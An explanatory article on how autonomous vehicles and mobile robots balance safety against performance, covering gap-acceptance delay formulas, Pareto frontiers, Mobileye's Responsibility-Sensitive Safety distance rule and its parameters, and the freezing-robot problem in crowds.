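# The trade-off between caution and performance in autonomous vehicles and robots

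## What is the conflict between caution and usefulness?

Autonomous vehicles and mobile robots operate in places where people walk, drive and work. Their builders want them to hurt nobody and to get a job done, such as carrying a passenger across town or bringing a shelf to a packing station. These aims conflict because the simplest ways to avoid harm are to keep farther away, go slower or stop, all of which make the job take longer. Too much caution can also make them less safe, since a car stopped in a live traffic lane is an obstacle.

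Performance means how well the machine does its job. Engineers use the term "conservatism" for caution beyond what the actual risk requires, which results in delay, lost throughput or blocked traffic. For example, the risk justifies slowing to a crawl outside a school at closing time, but doing the same there at midnight, with nobody about, is conservatism.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires both caution and usefulness. One clause requires the driving system to adapt to surrounding traffic, for instance by not disrupting its flow. The next gives the protection of human life the highest priority, but neither clause specifies how much disruption is acceptable for a given reduction in risk.

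### How an automated vehicle drives

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated conditions, without human supervision. It runs a loop of sensing, predicting, planning and acting. Waymo, the Alphabet company that operates driverless taxis in American cities, first maps an area down to its lane markers and kerbs, and the car's software compares live sensor data with that map to locate the car. Cameras detect traffic lights and signs. Lidar measures the distance to objects by timing laser pulses, and radar also measures their speed and works in rain, fog and snow. The software then classifies the objects around the car and predicts several possible paths for each. The part of the software called the planner uses those predictions to choose the car's path and speed, and the car steers, brakes or accelerates to follow that plan. Some newer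 systems use a single neural network for most of these tasks.

An error at one stage of the loop can cause errors at the next. The software may classify a plastic bag as a solid object, predict that it will cross the lane, and brake. Backup systems add more stops. Waymo's cars carry a second computer that halts the vehicle if the main one fails, and separate collision-avoidance systems that slow or stop it if the main system does not respond. Because stopping is the standard response to trouble, a false alarm delays the vehicle as much as a real one.

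The engineering standards body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). From Level 3 upward, the system performs the complete driving task. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains in plainer language that at Level 3 a person must still take over when prompted. At Level 4, nobody needs to take over as long as the vehicle stays inside its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the developer designed the system for. Choosing this domain is itself a way to set how cautious the system is. A developer who excludes snow removes the risk of driving in snow, but the vehicle then can't make the trips people want to take in it.

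When a Level 4 vehicle cannot continue its trip because of a breakdown, a software fault or weather it was not designed for, the system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. This is a stable state, usually a stop, that lowers the chance of a crash. European rules call for the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road.

Whether a stop in a traffic lane qualifies is disputed, and robotaxis have made such stops in several cities. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes a car that hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check its path to the shoulder. Stopping in the lane may be the best this car can now do. Under the center's analysis, the stop would still be a failure of the driving system, because nothing about the road or the rest of the vehicle kept the car from reaching the shoulder. If such stops were not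 counted as failures, any system that can stop would qualify as Level 4, however poorly its developer had equipped it.

International rules tend to take the opposite approach. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The UN Regulation among them entered a six-month adoption period after the United Nations received the text on 28 July (United Nations, 2026). Proposed guidance for that regulation lists acceptable end states ranging from a stop in the lane to the nearest parking spot, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules (*ADS guidance and interpretation document*). SAE justifies another proposal on the grounds that the regulation requires no report when a vehicle completes its stop in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). If that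 reading is correct, official counts of failed stops will omit some of the stops that matter most to other drivers.

### Measuring both sides

The simplest measure of road safety is crashes or injuries per mile. Because crashes are rare, engineers also use indirect measures such as time to collision, which is the distance to another vehicle divided by the closing speed. For example, a gap of thirty metres closing at ten metres a second gives three seconds. Performance measures include travel time, progress along the route and comfort. For vehicles with standing passengers, the European regulation generally caps horizontal acceleration at 2.4 metres per second squared. At junctions without signals, the average wait has long been a major performance indicator, according to *Average Delay at an Unsignalized Intersection with Two Major Streams*.

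Warehouse operators measure a robot's performance by the trips it makes or items it moves per hour, and its safety by the number and severity of its contacts with workers. Many warehouse robots slow or stop depending on how far away the nearest person is, a method called speed and separation monitoring. If a trip takes 60 seconds and these stops add 15 seconds, the robot makes 48 trips an hour instead of 60.

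Conservatism is harder to measure than either, because it depends on the actual risk. Those 15 seconds count as conservatism only to the extent that a robot that kept moving would have been just as safe, and an observer who sees only the stop cannot tell whether it would have been.

### Waiting for a gap

A car waits to turn across a stream of traffic. Vehicles arrive at random at an average rate of r per second, and the car goes only when the next one is at least t seconds away. The European regulation classes this choice, gap acceptance, among the tactical functions of driving, which play out over seconds. The mean wait is

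W = (e^(rt) − rt − 1) / r

W. F. Adams derived the formula for pedestrians in 1936, as Cowan (1984) recounts in *Adams' formula revised*. With random arrivals, the chance that a gap lasts at least t seconds is e^(−rt), so the car rejects an average of e^(rt) − 1 gaps before it finds one long enough. Rejected gaps last 1/r − t/(e^(rt) − 1) seconds on average. Multiplying these two averages gives W.

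With r = 0.2, or twelve vehicles a minute, the average gap is five seconds. The wait then depends heavily on how much margin the planner requires:

| Gap required | Chance that a gap is long enough | Gaps rejected on average | Mean wait | Cost of one more second of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 37% | 1.7 | 3.6 s | 2.0 s |
| 8 s | 20% | 4.0 | 11.8 s | 4.5 s |
| 12 s | 9% | 10.0 | 38 s | 11.2 s |

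Each added second of margin lengthens the wait by more than the last, because it makes suitable gaps rarer and the rejected gaps longer. The slope of W with respect to t is e^(rt) − 1, which equals the number of rejected gaps, so a car that already lets ten gaps go by waits about ten more seconds for each further second of margin. The safety benefit of each added second probably shrinks. Going from four seconds to five may prevent collisions, but going from eleven to twelve prevents very few.

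In real traffic, drivers keep about two seconds behind the car in front and travel in bunches. Cowan therefore expected the old formula to do badly on busy roads and derived a new one, in which the wait grows without limit as the road nears capacity. The new formula keeps the exponential term, so each extra second of required gap still adds more delay than the last. Cars queueing behind the first one add to the total delay. *Generalized gap acceptance models* cites an early study by Tanner for the result that mean delay grows without limit above a certain arrival rate on the side road. A longer required gap lowers that rate, so a single hesitant design could block a junction that human drivers get through.

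Researchers can watch a human driver accept or reject gaps, but the threshold t, called the critical gap, exists only in the driver's mind, as *Modeling gap acceptance behavior allowing for perceptual distortions and exogenous influences* (2025) explains. Engineers can set a machine's threshold, or at least find it by testing. This turns an individual habit into a design decision for a whole fleet, and somebody has to defend that decision. The law may give little help in making it. A British proposal on the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), treats waiting at an unprotected turn as normal interaction with traffic, so a long wait would not by itself amount to unreasonable disruption.

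### The frontier

Suppose an engineer plots every available vehicle design by safety and performance, then removes each design that another beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The remaining designs form what economists call a Pareto frontier. Among these designs, a safer one always performs worse.

If the waiting car's sensors and engine stay the same, each value of t gives one point on the frontier. Cutting t from twelve seconds to eight moves the car along the frontier, saving 26 seconds a turn but adding some risk. A sensor that measures the speed of oncoming cars more precisely moves the frontier itself, because the car can then use a shorter gap at the same risk. Better prediction can also do this, as can stronger brakes, which allow the car to abandon a manoeuvre later. Waymo (2026) describes one such improvement in its sixth-generation hardware, where lidar and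 radar maintain perception when bad weather limits the cameras. A car with only cameras would have to slow down or stop in that weather.

Examples of trading safety for performance are easy to find in the research. Among the planners compared in *HyPlan* (2025), one trained by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, reached the goal fastest but was less safe.

Many designs also sit inside the frontier, where they could improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) gives examples from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths through recorded traffic scenes. A planner trained for safety first repeatedly stopped short. A planner trained first to make progress and then to be safe went farther in the same scenes and stayed safe. A third system, whose training favoured progress throughout, collided in other scenes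 where the progress-then-safety planner did not. These scenes were chosen to illustrate the paper's method, so they show that such avoidable losses exist but not how common they are.

*Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) scored moments of real automated driving for safety, efficiency and interaction with others, and found that only 43 moments, or 0.23%, lay on the Pareto frontier. As a measure of the conflict between caution and usefulness, that figure deserves less weight than it first seems to. It implies a sample of nearly 19,000 moments, and if the three scores had been unrelated random numbers, about 55 moments in a sample of that size would have landed on the frontier by chance. The moments also differ in difficulty, and a car on an empty road can score well on everything in a way that no car at a crowded junction can. The gaps in the scores are more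 informative. The typical moment fell 0.45 short of the frontier on interaction, on a scale where 1 is ideal, compared with 0.19 on safety and 0.15 on efficiency.

When a company announces more assertive cars, shorter waits alone don't show whether it gave up some safety (a move along the frontier), improved the available trade-off (a shift of the frontier), or removed caution that wasn't making the cars safer (waste). Telling these apart requires comparing both safety figures and waiting times from before and after the change.

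### Proof and statistical evidence

Claims that a vehicle is safe come in two forms, one of which is a proof. Suppose a turning car needs five seconds to clear a junction and oncoming traffic never exceeds 50 km/h. An oncoming car travels less than 70 metres in those five seconds, so the two cannot collide if the nearest one is at least 70 metres away. The proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases nobody has ever driven, but it does not guarantee safety if an oncoming car is travelling at 80 km/h.

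Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, survey methods of this kind and find that they all share a limit. A guarantee is only as reliable as the model it is based on, so it can fail if the model leaves out an icy road. It can also fail if the vehicle detects a hazard too late for any action to avoid a crash. The survey also finds that researchers mostly have formal guarantees for physical hazards, but rely largely on tests for objects and situations unlike the training data.

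The other form is statistical. Waymo states that its data to date indicate fewer traffic injuries and deaths in the places where it operates. Such a finding covers whatever happened on those roads, including speeding drivers and ice, even if nobody listed those dangers beforehand. But it applies only to the places, conditions and software that produced the data, provides little evidence about outcomes too rare to have occurred often, and gives no assurance about any single turn. Simon Burton, a vehicle-safety director at Bosch, argues that developers must also present a structured argument that safe driving principles hold in all foreseeable circumstances, as far as is reasonably practicable. He expects the tension between such arguments and statistical evidence to ease as engineers analyse the causes of risk more systematically.

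The choice of evidence affects how a machine drives. Zheng and colleagues consider the trade-off between stronger guarantees and less conservative behaviour the most critical in their field. For the proof about the turning car to cover more drivers, the developer has to assume less about them, which makes the car wait longer.

### Where the excess comes from

Worst-case assumptions are one source of conservatism. If the planner must allow for oncoming cars at 80 km/h, the turning car needs 111 metres of clear road. Cars actually travelling at 50 km/h take eight seconds to cover that distance, so the assumption raises the mean wait from 3.6 seconds to 11.8. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of safe-distance formulas from the company Mobileye, uses assumptions of this type.

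Uncertainty increases the margin even without worst-case assumptions. A parked van may hide part of the road, or the speed estimates may be rough. Suppose the engineers add four seconds to cover this. That would lengthen the wait by about 13 seconds if the original gap were five seconds, and by 26 with the eight-second gap. Margins for sensing, prediction and planning that look modest when separate teams set them can together make the wait much longer.

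In a false alarm, by contrast, the machine reacts to a danger that is not there. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that brakes needlessly because it falsely detects a pedestrian. At the junction, detecting one phantom vehicle for every four real ones raises the apparent traffic rate from 0.2 to 0.25 vehicles a second. The mean wait then rises from 11.8 to 17.6 seconds for an eight-second gap, and from 38 to 64 seconds for a twelve-second gap.

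## How much room does a worst-case safety rule demand on the road?

RSS is a published attempt to specify which worst cases a vehicle must allow for and which it may ignore. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* because they thought test mileage could never show that a vehicle was safe enough. They estimated that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and they expected society to demand that machines be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, and any change to the planning software would mean starting the test again.

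A safety proof avoids the need to drive huge test distances, but no proof can show that a car will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't escape if the cars beside it steer into it, and forbidding it to be there would amount, they write, to "staying in the parking lot". They therefore chose a narrower goal, that the car should never cause an accident and should make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

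The RSS rules are also meant to be useful, meaning that a car can follow them without driving so defensively that it confuses people and blocks traffic. The RSS paper's example of a careful but useless rule is to change lanes only when nobody in the other lane would have to adjust. Under RSS, a car may merge from a side road in front of a car with priority, as long as that car can still stop in time.

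### From common sense to definitions

RSS starts from five rules that most drivers would recognise: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The mathematics then defines a safe distance, both along the road and sideways. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. Two cars side by side on a motorway are always too close lengthwise, but they are in danger only when one drifts too close to the other. Each car must then make a "proper response", which depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that has closed in on the car ahead must brake, and a car that has drifted must stop drifting. If they crash, the car that did not respond properly is responsible.

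### The following distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. The front car is travelling at speed v_f when it suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rule accounts for. It stops after a distance of v_f²/(2 b_max).

The rear car is travelling at v_r and takes p seconds to respond. In the worst case it spends those seconds accelerating at its greatest rate, a. It covers v_r p + a p²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + a p. Then it brakes at b_min, the least braking it guarantees, and stops after another (v_r + a p)²/(2 b_min). To stop behind the front car it needs a starting gap of at least

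d = v_r p + a p²/2 + (v_r + a p)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative, as it can be when the front car is much faster.

This compares only the places where the cars stop, so it doesn't show whether they could touch before then. They can't if b_min is smaller than b_max. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is the slower one, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

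Without that condition the formula can fail. Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, plot a rear car travelling at 30 m/s that responds in one second and brakes at 10 m/s². The front car is 20 metres ahead, travels at 20 m/s and brakes at only 3 m/s². A gap of 8.3 metres would be enough if only the stopping points mattered and the rear car did not accelerate during its response. But even with the 20-metre gap, the rear car reaches the front car after 1.8 seconds, while both are moving. It would need almost 24 metres to avoid a collision. A car with good brakes behind a heavily loaded lorry could be in this position.

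### Why a compliant follower never hits the car ahead

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a following car that always responds properly never runs into the car in front, as long as the car in front brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse.

The follower starts at a standstill and may not move until the gap is safe. No collision can happen while the gap stays safe, because the gap would have to become unsafe first. If the gap shrinks to d, the follower has exactly the room the formula allows for a late response and a full stop. Once it responds, either the gap becomes safe again, or the follower stops without touching the front car and must wait for a safe gap before moving. Both outcomes return the follower to a state already covered, so the same reasoning applies for the rest of the trip.

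The car only has to check whether it could stop from where it is now, not predict what every driver will do over the next minute. It can also consider each neighbouring car separately, work out the greatest acceleration that each one allows, and keep to the lowest of these limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this method would fail if a front car also had to speed up for someone approaching fast from behind. A car between a tailgater and a braking leader would then have to accelerate and brake at once. RSS doesn't require the front car to speed up, which matters in rear-end crashes.

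### What the formula does to a motorway lane

*Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies RSS to air-taxi routes, notes that the rule gives formal assurance of safety but not of traffic flow. On a road, the rule's parameters determine the flow. If every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the required gap, d, at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a lane carries 3,600 × 30/(d + 5) vehicles an hour. The table uses a = 2 m/s² throughout.

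| Response time p | Follower's guaranteed braking b_min | Leader's hardest braking b_max | Required gap d | Vehicles per lane-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 69.9 m | 1,440 |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 102.8 m | 1,000 |
| 0.3 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30.9 m | 3,010 |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 12 m/s² | 88.6 m | 1,150 |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | no limit | 126.1 m | 820 |
| 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 130.7 m | 800 |

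The first row uses example values that Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, takes from a study of recorded driving. The last row halves both braking rates, as a slippery road might. For comparison, drivers who keep two seconds behind the car in front would leave 60 metres at this speed, and a lane of them would carry about 1,660 vehicles an hour. The first set of parameters cuts that flow by 13% and the second by 40%, while the third raises it by about 80%. The same proof covers all of them, so the balance between caution and throughput depends entirely on the parameters.

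About 56 of the 69.9 metres are needed because the rule allows for the leader braking twice as hard as the follower. The follower covers another 9 metres at constant speed during its 0.3-second response, and the possibility that it was accelerating adds 4.6. Faster computers can do little to reduce the braking part, which grows with the square of the speed, so the rule requires more room on a motorway than in town. With the first row's parameters, a lane carries the most traffic, about 2,270 vehicles an hour, at only 33 km/h.

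The required gap still depends on response time. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) placed a dummy object in front of a simulated car and timed the software's reaction over 500 runs. In 99% of cases it reacted within 0.319 seconds when all the software ran on board, and within 0.450 seconds when a remote server planned the path over a wireless link. At 30 m/s, the slower reaction adds six metres to the required gap. In their real test car, sensing and object detection bring the on-board reaction time to roughly half a second, for which the formula gives a gap of about 79 metres.

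### Who should choose the parameters?

The leader's hardest braking, b_max, is difficult to set because the follower can't know it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A high b_max makes it unlikely that a real car will brake harder than the rule allows for, but it lengthens every gap. With no limit, the follower has to treat each car ahead as if it were already standing still. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020), then at Intel, uses the example of a race car to show that a vehicle that had to guarantee it would never hit anything in front would always have to leave room for the best brakes on any road in the world. Weast calls such a car safe but not very useful.

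The *Parameter Discussion* for Intel's open-source RSS software suggests conservative starting values. They assume that the automated car accelerates at 3.5 m/s² during a one-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². At 50 km/h, these values require a gap of 41 metres. The usual German advice is to leave a gap in metres equal to half the speed in km/h, which would be 25 metres. Intel concedes that the parameters may need adjusting to allow reasonable driving.

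The sideways values are tighter still. A two-metre-wide car in the middle of a three-metre lane has half a metre on each side. For two such cars to pass in neighbouring lanes without triggering a response, each must be able to drift for the full response time, correct itself and still stay within that half metre. With the two-second response that Intel assumes for human drivers, this works only if nobody accelerates sideways at more than about 0.2 m/s² and everyone corrects at 0.8 m/s². According to the same document, cars are physically capable of much more. So the rule allows normal overtaking by excluding sudden swerves from its worst case.

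Setting a parameter too low voids the guarantee but doesn't necessarily cause a crash. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². Suppose a follower keeps the 69.9-metre gap, which assumes the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s², and the leader then brakes at 12. If the follower brakes at only its guaranteed 4 m/s², it needs 19 metres more than it has. If it can brake at 8, it stops with about 40 metres to spare. RSS sets only a minimum for the follower's braking, so a car that can brake harder than that has a reserve that the formula leaves out.

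Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to fix the values. They argue that the parameters define what every driver, human or machine, may assume about the others. That is a good reason for common values, since a gap is safe only if both drivers measure it against the same expectations. Developers also have an incentive to pick a low b_max, because it makes their cars faster and smoother while people in other cars bear part of the risk.

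RSS assumes that the front car will brake no harder than b_max, and regulation would turn that assumption into a duty when the car behind is already too close. If b_max were set below 12 m/s², a driver in that position who braked at 12 m/s² to save a child would break the rule. Intel doubts that it is possible or tolerable to limit cars to less braking than they are capable of. Weast adds that a safe distance means different things in Germany and Italy, which suggests setting the rule's parameters by country and perhaps by road.

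IEEE standard 2846, published in 2022, covers assumptions in safety-related models for automated driving. Hasuo, writing while the standard was being developed, singled it out among efforts to define where a manufacturer's responsibility ends. It specifies the kinds of behaviour developers must make assumptions about, such as how hard the car ahead may brake, but doesn't set the values, which determine whether a lane carries 1,000 or 3,000 vehicles an hour.

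### How RSS distances compare with real traffic

A car that keeps any formal safe distance will leave more room than many of the drivers around it. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) reports that slightly more than half of the drivers in Waymo's published recordings kept strictly to a safety-distance rule, based on 14.3 million data points. Most of the rest fell only a little short, and some of the worst cases were data errors in which the detected vehicles overlapped.

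Althoff and Lösch tested whether the extra room would make automated cars a poor fit for ordinary traffic. Critics often argue that it would, because a large gap encourages other drivers to cut in. The cautious car would then have to drop back, which could open a new gap for the next driver. The researchers took recordings of 6,101 vehicles on US Highway 101 and 2,442 on a city boulevard, kept every vehicle's movements as they were, and changed only the follower's reaction time.

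| Share of gaps too short to avoid a crash if the leader brakes fully | Two-second reaction (human) | 0.3-second reaction (machine) |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, normal following | 61.0% | 1.1% |
| Boulevard, normal following | 51.6% | 3.3% |
| Highway, just after another vehicle merges in front | 78.6% | 14.1% |
| Boulevard, just after another vehicle merges in front | 48.3% | 10.6% |

Althoff and Lösch concluded that automated cars could keep a safe distance and still harmonise with traffic. That result depends on the favourable assumption that both cars brake at 8 m/s², which they justified on the grounds that grip varies little between tyres on the same dry road. They also left out acceleration during the response. The braking term then disappears for two cars at equal speed, so at 30 m/s the follower needs only nine metres, where RSS with the parameters in the first row above requires 69.9.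 The study therefore shows that an automated car's quick reactions can make up for its caution if it brakes as hard as the car in front. It doesn't show that a car guaranteed only to brake comfortably would fit in, and on a busy highway other drivers are much more likely to merge into a 70-metre gap than a nine-metre one.

In a Shanghai study, *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested RSS on 6,146 car-following episodes from recordings of everyday driving, 223 of them near-crashes. They built the original RSS distance and a modified one into two standard speed controllers. The original proved overly conservative. The modified version replaced the greatest possible acceleration during the response time with the car's acceleration a moment earlier, and added a small gap for standing traffic. Cars using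 it drove faster on average, followed more closely and accelerated more comfortably. RSS also made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe than they were with the human driver. For most near-crashes, the average shortest time to collision rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with the other.

Intel considered a similar modification and decided against it. A car ought to know whether it is about to accelerate, so the caution that the modification removes seems unnecessary, but the car would also have to foresee unintended acceleration, for instance on a downhill stretch. And if the formula became law, the distance would apply whether or not the car planned to accelerate. The modification shortens the distance more when the response time is longer. At 30 m/s, it removes at most 4.6 metres out of 69.9 with a 0.3-second response time, but up to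 16.5 out of 102.8 with a one-second response time.

Under a worst-case safety rule, following another car is also easier than changing lanes. Ioannou and Monteiro (2022), in *Highway Safety and Traffic Flow Analysis of Mixed traffic*, argue that the conflict between safety and flow often stays hidden until cars have to change lanes. They simulated highway traffic with gaps based on worst-case braking, though they did not refer to RSS by name. A car changing lanes behaved as if it were in both lanes, so it needed a safe gap in each. Automated cars that accepted no risk could reduce the highway's flow. To match human drivers, they had to accept small risks during lane changes. Ioannou and Monteiro measured these risks by how severe a worst-case collision would be and how long the car was exposed to it.

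When the car behind in the target lane opened a gap at another car's request, the fleet improved on both safety and flow without accepting any risk. Communication therefore shifts the frontier, while accepting risk only moves a car along it. But this shift depends on having other cars that can cooperate. In traffic mixed with human drivers, the cars still behaved safely but did not significantly improve flow, and they made the highway as a whole much safer only when they were a large share of the vehicles.

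### What computer-checked proofs found

Mobileye wrote its proofs by hand, and such proofs can contain mistakes. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, rebuilt the rule in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems in which software controls continuous motion. They confirmed that RSS prevents collisions between cars following one another and between cars approaching head-on in the same lane. The proof for following cars relies on the fact that, throughout the drive, the point where the rear car could stop with its guaranteed braking never passes the point where the front car would stop with its hardest braking.

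They also proved that the distance is the shortest possible. If the cars start any closer, some sequence of events within the assumptions ends in a collision. That sequence needs everything to go wrong together, with the rear car accelerating for the whole response time, the lead car braking at its limit, and the rear car then braking at only the assumed minimum rate. Still, a cleverer formula cannot shorten the gap. Shortening it requires changing the assumptions, improving the car, or allowing it other responses. Hasuo mentions an extension that allows the car to swerve as well as brake, so it needs less distance, though it would presumably need clear space to swerve into.

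In their computer-checked version, Strauss and Mitsch list b_min < b_max among the conditions that must hold at the start. The original 2017 paper introduces this condition only partway through the proof, and Hasuo, who restates the argument case by case, calls it crucial. A developer who raised b_min to shorten the gaps, as in the third row of the table, would need to know that it must stay below b_max.

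Sideways safety remains unproved in KeYmaera X. A car has to stop before it can go from forwards to reverse, so a proof can treat those two cases separately. But a car can go from drifting left to drifting right without pausing, so the sideways cases can't be separated in the same way. Mobileye's argument for sideways safety therefore still depends on the paper proof.

Hasuo also separates two claims that RSS tends to combine. The first, that a car obeying the rule does not collide if others behave as assumed, is a theorem. The second, that the car has acted responsibly, rests on an informal argument, because nobody has defined phrases such as "cut in recklessly" precisely enough to prove anything about them. Each type of road situation needs its own rule and proof, and there are a great many types. Proving that a whole driving system obeys the rules is even harder when much of it consists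 of machine learning, so Hasuo favours a simple supervisor that takes over from the complex software when the car is about to break a rule.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem applies to true distances and speeds, but a car has only measurements. If the follower overestimates the leader's speed by 1 m/s at 30 m/s, it leaves a gap nearly four metres too short. If it fails to detect the leader, it doesn't apply the rule at all. Weast proposes adding some distance for small errors and building two separate sensing systems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. If each makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the mistakes are independent, both fail together once in 100 million hours. This estimate depends heavily on independence. If one in a hundred of the cameras' mistakes had a cause that also defeated the other system, both would fail together once in a million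 hours, a hundred times as often.

The response time, p, is also uncertain. In the proof, p is a maximum, but Dehler and colleagues use the value that their software meets 99% of the time. At ten decisions a second, they would expect the software to run late about once every ten seconds. They consider this acceptable because the next decision comes a tenth of a second later. They may well be right, since a late decision matters only if it coincides with an emergency, but the safety claim then rests on a statistical judgement rather than a proof.

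How well RSS prevents crashes also depends on other drivers. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) extend RSS to early, gentle braking in cars with human drivers. They claim that if every vehicle complied, crashes caused by driving decisions would become rare, though they exclude hardware failures, perception mistakes and software bugs. But most vehicles on the road won't comply for a long time, and Qi (2024), in *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow*, concludes that RSS alone cannot guarantee safety among human-driven vehicles.

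A car can avoid blame for a crash without avoiding the crash itself. Weast writes that a car that brakes for something that isn't there will cause discomfort but no crash, as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. But Althoff and Lösch found that about six in ten of the gaps human drivers left on Highway 101 were too short. The fifth rule requires a car to avoid a crash when it can, but a car surrounded by traffic may be unable to.

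The parameters affect this risk too. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s with a human driver 30 metres behind, who takes two seconds to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². The traffic ahead stops suddenly. If the automated car has kept the 69.9-metre gap, it can brake at 4 m/s², and the human driver never gets closer than 14 metres. If it has kept the 30.9-metre gap that doubles the lane's capacity, it may have to brake at 6 m/s², and the human driver hits it after 3.8 seconds, travelling about 30 km/h faster. In both cases the automated car has obeyed RSS and the human driver was following too closely.

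## Why do cautious robots get stuck among people?

People on foot can turn or stop at any moment, and no lane markings limit where they go. A robot in a crowd therefore has to predict where each person will be before it can choose a path. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the freezing robot problem, in which the planner rates every way forward as unsafe once the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive moves, although a usable path typically exists.

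### How predictions close off every path

A simple planner assumes that each person will keep walking at the same velocity. It also tracks how wrong that assumption could be, and Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that the possible error grows with every step the planner looks ahead. If the robot's estimates of a person's position and velocity have standard errors of σ₀ and σᵥ, the error in the predicted position after t seconds is

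σ(t) = √(σ₀² + σᵥ²t²)

Random changes of pace add more uncertainty. This example uses a σ₀ of 0.1 metres and a σᵥ of 0.3 m/s. The navigation method *CoCoNav* (2026) models a person as a circle with a radius of 0.25 metres and the robot as a circle with a radius of 0.35 metres, so their centres must stay at least 0.6 metres apart. If the robot also leaves a margin of two standard errors on each side, each person blocks a strip 2(0.6 + 2σ) metres wide.

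| Seconds ahead | Standard error | Width one person blocks | Room left between people 4 m apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 m | 1.6 m | 2.4 m |
| 1 | 0.32 m | 2.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 0.61 m | 3.6 m | 0.4 m |
| 3 | 0.91 m | 4.8 m | none |

Suppose three people walk side by side towards the robot, four metres apart, in a hall 12 metres wide. They are six metres away and the gap is closing at 2 m/s, so they will reach the robot in three seconds. By then the predicted strips will overlap and reach both walls, so the robot stops. Yet if the three people walk straight on, there will be 2.8 metres of room between each neighbouring pair.

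As a remedy, some planners hold the error at its present value in the calculation, since the robot will measure everyone's position again long before it meets them. In the hall, that keeps 2.4 metres open. Trautman accepts that this works if the crowd is sparse enough.

Wider margins can also be worthwhile. In *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation*, Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot estimate its own prediction errors as it drove and add them to its clearance. Over 300 paired runs with a moving obstacle, the share with physical contact fell from 10% to 1.33%, and runs took an average of 0.68 seconds longer. That is a small delay for the gain in safety, but the result probably depends on having space to spare. In the hall, a wider margin would leave the robot without a usable gap sooner.

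### Why perfect prediction is not enough

Trautman and Krause went further and argued that prediction errors have little to do with freezing. They considered a planner given the exact future path of every person. It scores each route the robot could take by its length, plus penalties for collisions. Each additional person takes up more of a fixed space, so the best available score can't improve, and in a dense enough crowd no free route remains. Uncertainty spreads each person over a larger area, so a planner that freezes with perfect predictions will also freeze with real ones.

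A small group can block a cautious robot. Even with a "perfect" prediction of their paths, the robot finds no gap between five friends walking abreast, one metre apart, because each blocks a strip 1.2 metres wide. It must go around them, or stop if they fill the corridor. A person coming the other way would usually get through, because the friends would shift to make room. The prediction leaves this out because it describes what the group will do if nobody approaches.

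The argument proves that better prediction of each person separately can't prevent freezing at every density. It doesn't prove that prediction has little to do with freezing, since better prediction solved the problem in the 12-metre hall. Density also isn't the only cause. In *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) point out that robots can perform badly close to people even in sparse crowds, which they attribute to the robot's misjudgement of the human rather than a lack of space.

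### Predicting the robot and the people together

A planner could instead assume that everyone will give way to the robot whatever it does, which would keep it from freezing. But slides in Trautman and Patel's *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* repeat the objection that this assumption gives the robot control over the crowd, which would make it obnoxious and potentially dangerous. Trautman and Krause preferred to treat the robot as one more walker and predict everyone's movements jointly, with each making some room for the others.

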